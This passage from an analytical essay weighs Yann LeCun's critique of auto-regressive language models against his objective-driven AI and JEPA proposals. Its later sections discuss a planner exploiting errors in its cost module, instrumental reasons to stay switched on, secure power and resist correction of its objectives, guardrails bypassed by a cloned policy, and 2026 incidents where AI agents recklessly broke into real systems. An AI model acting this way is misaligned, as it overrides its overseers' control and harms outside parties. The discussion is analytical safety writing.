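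LeCun no longer claims that his original argument applies to every subject. The formula (1-e)^n is the same whatever the tokens are about, and a model uses the same number of layers for a proof as for a recipe. If these two arguments were enough to rule out reliable reasoning, they would rule it out in mathematics too. His remaining claim, about continuous and unpredictable surroundings, is separate and needs its own evidence.

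In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of actions. But it falls well short of refuting him, because a simulated body has no worn joints or dirty cameras, and a household robot that failed four times in ten would be too unreliable to keep using. The result casts doubt on the view that language models will never be able to reason and plan, but it is compatible with the view that they cannot yet do so.

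### The five-year prediction

LeCun predicted that within five years, by March 2028, nobody in their right mind would use auto-regressive models. With 15 months left, the prediction looks very likely to fail. Dieleman (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, writes in the August survey *Continuous diffusion language models* that modern language models are still "by and large, autoregressive". In April, LeCun (2026) wrote on X that he had never called language models useless, that they were useful with all the "bells and whistles" people were adding, and "I use them."

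The most developed alternative for text is the diffusion language model. It starts with a whole passage of blanks or random tokens and improves it in rounds, working on many positions at once. Image generators use the same idea, which researchers first applied to text in 2021. Progress was slow, and in 2023 Ishaan Gulrajani and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that their version needed 64 times as much training computation as an auto-regressive model to do equally well.

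Diffusion models are now commercial products. TWIML AI's *The Race to Production-Grade Diffusion LLMs with Stefano Ermon* (2026) describes Mercury 2, from Ermon's company Inception Labs, as five to ten times faster than small frontier models. Dieleman points to two releases from large companies, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion. The main attraction is speed, but many of these models choose several tokens at the same time as if the choices were independent, so the fewer rounds they take, the worse the words fit together. Dieleman adds that researchers lack a common way of evaluating diffusion models, which makes some of them look better than they are. He also points out that diffusion can succeed without displacing auto-regressive models, because one system can use both, with a diffusion model drafting several tokens and an auto-regressive model checking them.

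Even if diffusion models completely replaced auto-regressive ones, that would confirm only part of what LeCun predicted. Some diffusion models can revise an early word in the light of a later one, which meets his demand for a design that is not auto-regressive. But they learn from text, like auto-regressive models, and diffusion does not itself give them the world model that he thinks planning requires. His own 2023 design for a dialogue system plans an answer in abstract form, then uses an auto-regressive decoder to put it into words. If that design had taken over the market on schedule, people would still be using an auto-regressive language model in 2028, though only as the last stage of a larger system.

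## The proposed alternative and its promise of safety

LeCun published his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), nine months before the New York debate. By 2023 he was calling this approach objective-driven AI. Before acting, an objective-driven system searches for actions whose predicted results minimise given objective functions.

### Planning with a world model

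The design has six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. The world model predicts the results of proposed actions. The cost module scores any state, real or predicted, with higher scores for worse states. The actor proposes actions and improves them. The short-term memory stores states with their costs, and the configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

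Part of the cost is fixed and part is learned. Developers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which for a robot might include a low battery, an overload on its joints or signs that a person nearby is in pain. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the system does not have to simulate everything to the end. The total cost of a state s is

C(s) = u_1 IC_1(s) + ... + u_k IC_k(s) + v_1 TC_1(s) + ... + v_l TC_l(s)

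where the IC terms are fixed, the TC terms are learned, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. In his July 2023 slides for MIT, LeCun described the costs in terms of their purpose. A task objective measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives are fixed terms meant to keep the system safe.

His example was a trip from his office at NYU to Paris. Nobody could plan such a trip one muscle movement at a time, so the system plans at several levels. At the top level, it tries to minimize the distance to Paris through large actions, such as getting to the airport. Getting there then becomes the goal of the level below, where the actions include going down to the street and taking a taxi.

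A planning cycle at the lower level starts when the perception module encodes the scene in the office. The actor proposes walking downstairs and hailing a taxi. The world model predicts the state after each action, and the cost module scores these states on their distance from the airport and on any guardrails, such as a penalty for stepping into traffic. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total cost, and the world model simulates it again, repeating until the cost stops falling. The system carries out only the first action or the first few, stores the states and costs, and begins a new cycle from what it now perceives, so it can switch to the train if no taxi comes.

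LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the system can lower the total cost by making small adjustments to its actions. A choice between a taxi and a train cannot be adjusted gradually, so the system has to search through the options. The search can become very large because the world is only partly predictable. With three possible outcomes at each step, a 20-step plan could unfold in about 3.5 billion ways, and the system would have to ignore most of them.

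Engineers have used this kind of planning, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns its world model and part of its costs. He writes that almost none of the paper's ideas are new and that his contribution is to combine them. Gary Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, still complains that LeCun repeated points Marcus had made for years without crediting him. He adds that Jürgen Schmidhuber, another deep learning pioneer, was trying to build such world models in the 1990s. This complaint about credit has little bearing on whether the design would work.

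A more serious gap is the configurator, which has to break "go to Paris" into subgoals. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and does not explain how it could learn to do this.

### Predicting representations with JEPA

A model that tries to predict each pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as the ripples on a pond. JEPA, short for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, avoids this by predicting an abstract representation of what comes next. One encoder network turns the present scene x into a representation s_x, another turns the later scene y into s_y, and a predictor tries to get from the first to the second. The training error is

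E = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures the difference between the real and the predicted representation, and z stands for whatever x does not reveal. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, the representations can keep its position and speed and leave out the trees, while z records whether it turns left or right.

Training that only minimises this error can fail completely. If both encoders output a row of zeros for every scene, the predictor can output zeros too. The error is then zero, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels cannot cheat in this way, because the real pixels are fixed. LeCun's remedy is a training cost with four terms:

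- Maximise the information that s_x carries about x.
- Maximise the information that s_y carries about y.
- Minimise the error in predicting s_y.
- Minimise the information in z.

The first two terms rule out constant outputs. The last is needed because z could otherwise contain the whole answer, and the predictor would copy it and ignore the present scene. Measuring information directly is difficult, so LeCun recommends approximating it with a method called VICReg. Over a batch of examples, VICReg requires each number in the representation to vary by at least a set amount and pushes the correlations between different numbers towards zero.

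### Results since 2022

Meta published the best-documented test on robots in June 2025, in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), which LeCun co-authored. The researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements.

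The researchers gave the system a picture of the desired result, and it planned movements that it predicted would match the picture. Using robot arms in two laboratories, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects. The researchers had collected no training data from those robots and used no reward for success. This is good evidence that a system can learn much of what it needs to know about objects by watching, and then needs only a small amount of robot data to plan.

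The experiment tests only part of LeCun's proposal. The researchers supplied the subgoals, so it does not show that a system can work out on its own that going to Paris starts with a taxi. Instead of using LeCun's four terms to prevent collapse, they took the target representations from a slowly updated average of the encoder, a copy that the training step did not adjust directly.

V-JEPA 2's robot predictor is itself auto-regressive. When it predicts several steps ahead, each predicted frame becomes input for the next prediction, so errors can build up much as LeCun said they do in language models. The robot limits this build-up by acting, looking again and making a new plan. An agent built on a language model can do something similar by running code and reading the result.

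LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company is based in Paris and builds world models for industry, according to Constantin's *'I think he's completely deluded'* (2026). VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* mentions its partnership with the healthcare company Nabla.

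Much less is public about what AMI Labs has built. According to Tech Times, papers that LeCun's circle released in late May 2026 prove the target that JEPA aims for but show that current models "stay brittle". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a September TechCrunch story, gives AMI Labs as the leading example of this secrecy. V-JEPA 2 therefore remains the more informative evidence, although it comes from LeCun's time at Meta.

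### What the guardrails guarantee

LeCun bases his safety claim on the fact that an objective-driven system calculates its guardrail costs for every plan it considers. RLHF, by contrast, happens during training, and afterwards no part of a language model has to check each answer against a rule. In the MIT slides, LeCun wrote that minimising costs "gives guarantees" and that a dialogue system of this kind would not need RLHF. In a later *Newsweek* interview, quoted by VentureBeat, he said of such systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

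The design has advantages, since developers could add a guardrail without retraining the world model and inspect a plan's predicted results before the system acts. A forum post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, argues that a separate check could reject any plan that leads to a catastrophic state. One commenter replied that the world model would still be a mass of numbers produced by training, so people would first have to work out what the numbers mean.

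However, the planner can compare only predicted costs. In this invented example, Plan B completes the task at a lower cost than Plan A, but the system badly underestimates how dangerous Plan B is.

| | Task cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Predicted total | True guardrail cost | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 11 |

The planner picks B because 1.5 is less than 2. It has worked as designed, but the result is more than five times as costly as the safe plan. Tripling the guardrail's weight would help here by raising B's predicted total to 2.5. However, no weight would help if the system predicted a guardrail cost of zero, and a very heavy weight would make it reject useful plans over tiny risks.

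Searching through more plans can make this worse. Suppose the planner compares Plan A with a million plans that are faster but as dangerous as B, and the system underestimates the danger of only ten of them. A random choice would select one of those ten about once in 100,000 tries, while a thorough search for the lowest predicted cost would select one every time.

LeCun listed "Planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve in the same slides in which he promised safety. He also suggested planning for the worst case instead of the average. That would rule out a plan with a possible bad outcome if the world model included that outcome, but it would make no difference if the model missed it. JEPA also discards details that are hard to predict, and a guardrail cannot respond to a hazard that the representation leaves out.

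Some actions would bypass the guardrails. Planning is slow, so the 2022 paper also describes a fast network that learns to copy the planner's choices and then acts without using the world model or the cost functions. This is behaviour cloning with the planner as the expert, and it has the weakness that Razied saw in language models. The DAgger remedy would at least be easier to apply here, since the planner could supply the corrections that people would otherwise have to provide.

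LeCun's dialogue system applies guardrails to the abstract plan, not to the decoder's words, so the decoder could turn a sound plan into a false sentence. His suggested guardrails include factuality and toxicity. Nobody has a formula for either, so developers would probably have to train a network to recognise them. The system's safety would then still depend on training, but only of a smaller part that developers could test separately.

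### Which fixed costs would be safe

Even a perfect world model would not settle what the fixed costs should be. This is the central criticism made by Steven Byrnes, who researches the problem full-time. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he points out that the 2022 paper offers only a few sentence fragments on costs that would make a system kind or obedient.

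Some of the costs that LeCun does suggest could make a system harder to control. If one of them penalizes a low battery and the system predicts that people may refuse to recharge it, the system has a reason to secure its own power supply. Safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, because these help with almost any goal. Removing the battery term would not solve the problem, since a system designing a better solar cell would also be more likely to succeed if nobody could switch it off.

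LeCun also suggests costs that reward human joy and penalise human pain, but Byrnes had to guess how these might work. In his version, people rate video frames for signs of joy, praise or pain, and developers train a network on the ratings, then freeze it as part of the intrinsic cost. A system with this cost could score very well by keeping people strapped to beds on a heroin drip while they thank it. Because the planner searches for low costs, it might also exploit mistakes in the cost module, such as odd video textures that the frozen network wrongly scores highly.

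Byrnes thinks the problem is solvable, since human brains evidently contain something that makes most people care about others. But he objects that nobody knows how to write that something down, and that LeCun treats the problem as one detail among many. The objection is strongest for a system with wide powers and a general task. For a factory robot arm, developers can measure force directly and limit it, and that kind of guardrail could work well.

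One commenter on *Safety Implications* called the design a utility maximiser, a system that always picks the action with the best expected score, and said such systems are "dangerous by default". Another answered that the configurator keeps changing the costs, so the system has no single lasting goal. The first replied that it still chooses by expected score at any moment. On the first commenter's view, LeCun would be replacing models that mostly imitate people with the kind of goal-pursuing planner safety researchers have long feared. The contrast is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2022, because developers now also train language models to achieve goals.

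In the MIT slides, LeCun replied that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, even in humans, and that people who expect robots to take over are projecting human nature onto machines. This answers a claim about motives, but instrumental convergence does not require a desire to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made this point to him in a 2019 Facebook discussion, partly reproduced on the French site Parlons Futur. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

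LeCun's other, more practical reply is that developers would refine the objectives by trial and error in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. He compared this with law making, through which people already set objectives for "human and superhuman entities". Lawmakers do close loopholes after someone finds them, but the 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable and closed to outside modification, so developers would have to correct it between versions. A capable planner might also predict that new objectives would stop it from achieving its present ones, which would give it a reason to resist the correction.

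### LeCun on risk and the incidents of 2026

LeCun's main claims in New York in March 2023 concerned reliability and planning, not catastrophe. That spring he wrote on Twitter that alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend, would be manageable and less difficult than many claimed. He added that this was "mere speculation" until someone had a design for human-level AI, and compared the debate to discussing the safety of airliners in 1890. At MIT in July, he accepted that human-level AI would carry risks, like every technology, but wrote that "all those risks can be mitigated". If bad people got hold of powerful AI, he expected the "Good Guys' AI police" to be superior.

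LeCun was still confident in an interview *Fortune* published on 1 October 2026. That year, AI agents from several companies had broken into outside computer systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he was equally unconcerned about these incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

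Anthropic had reached a different judgement about four incidents involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These facts fit LeCun's account, but Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

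Both accounts can be true, because a faulty sandbox explains how a model could reach outside systems, and the model's conduct explains why it carried on once there were signs that those systems were real. But LeCun's account creates a problem for his own proposal. In 2023 he had relied on developers using sandboxes to find and correct bad objectives, and by 2026 he was saying that leading laboratories could not build sandboxes properly. And if agents can do exactly what people ask and still break into other people's computers, limiting a system to its given goals does not by itself make it safe.

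LeCun could answer that the agents lacked a good world model. According to Brown University, he said in his April 2026 lecture that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". An objective-driven system might have a guardrail against breaking into real computers, but if its world model treated the test as a simulation, it would predict no real break-in and the guardrail would not penalize the plan.
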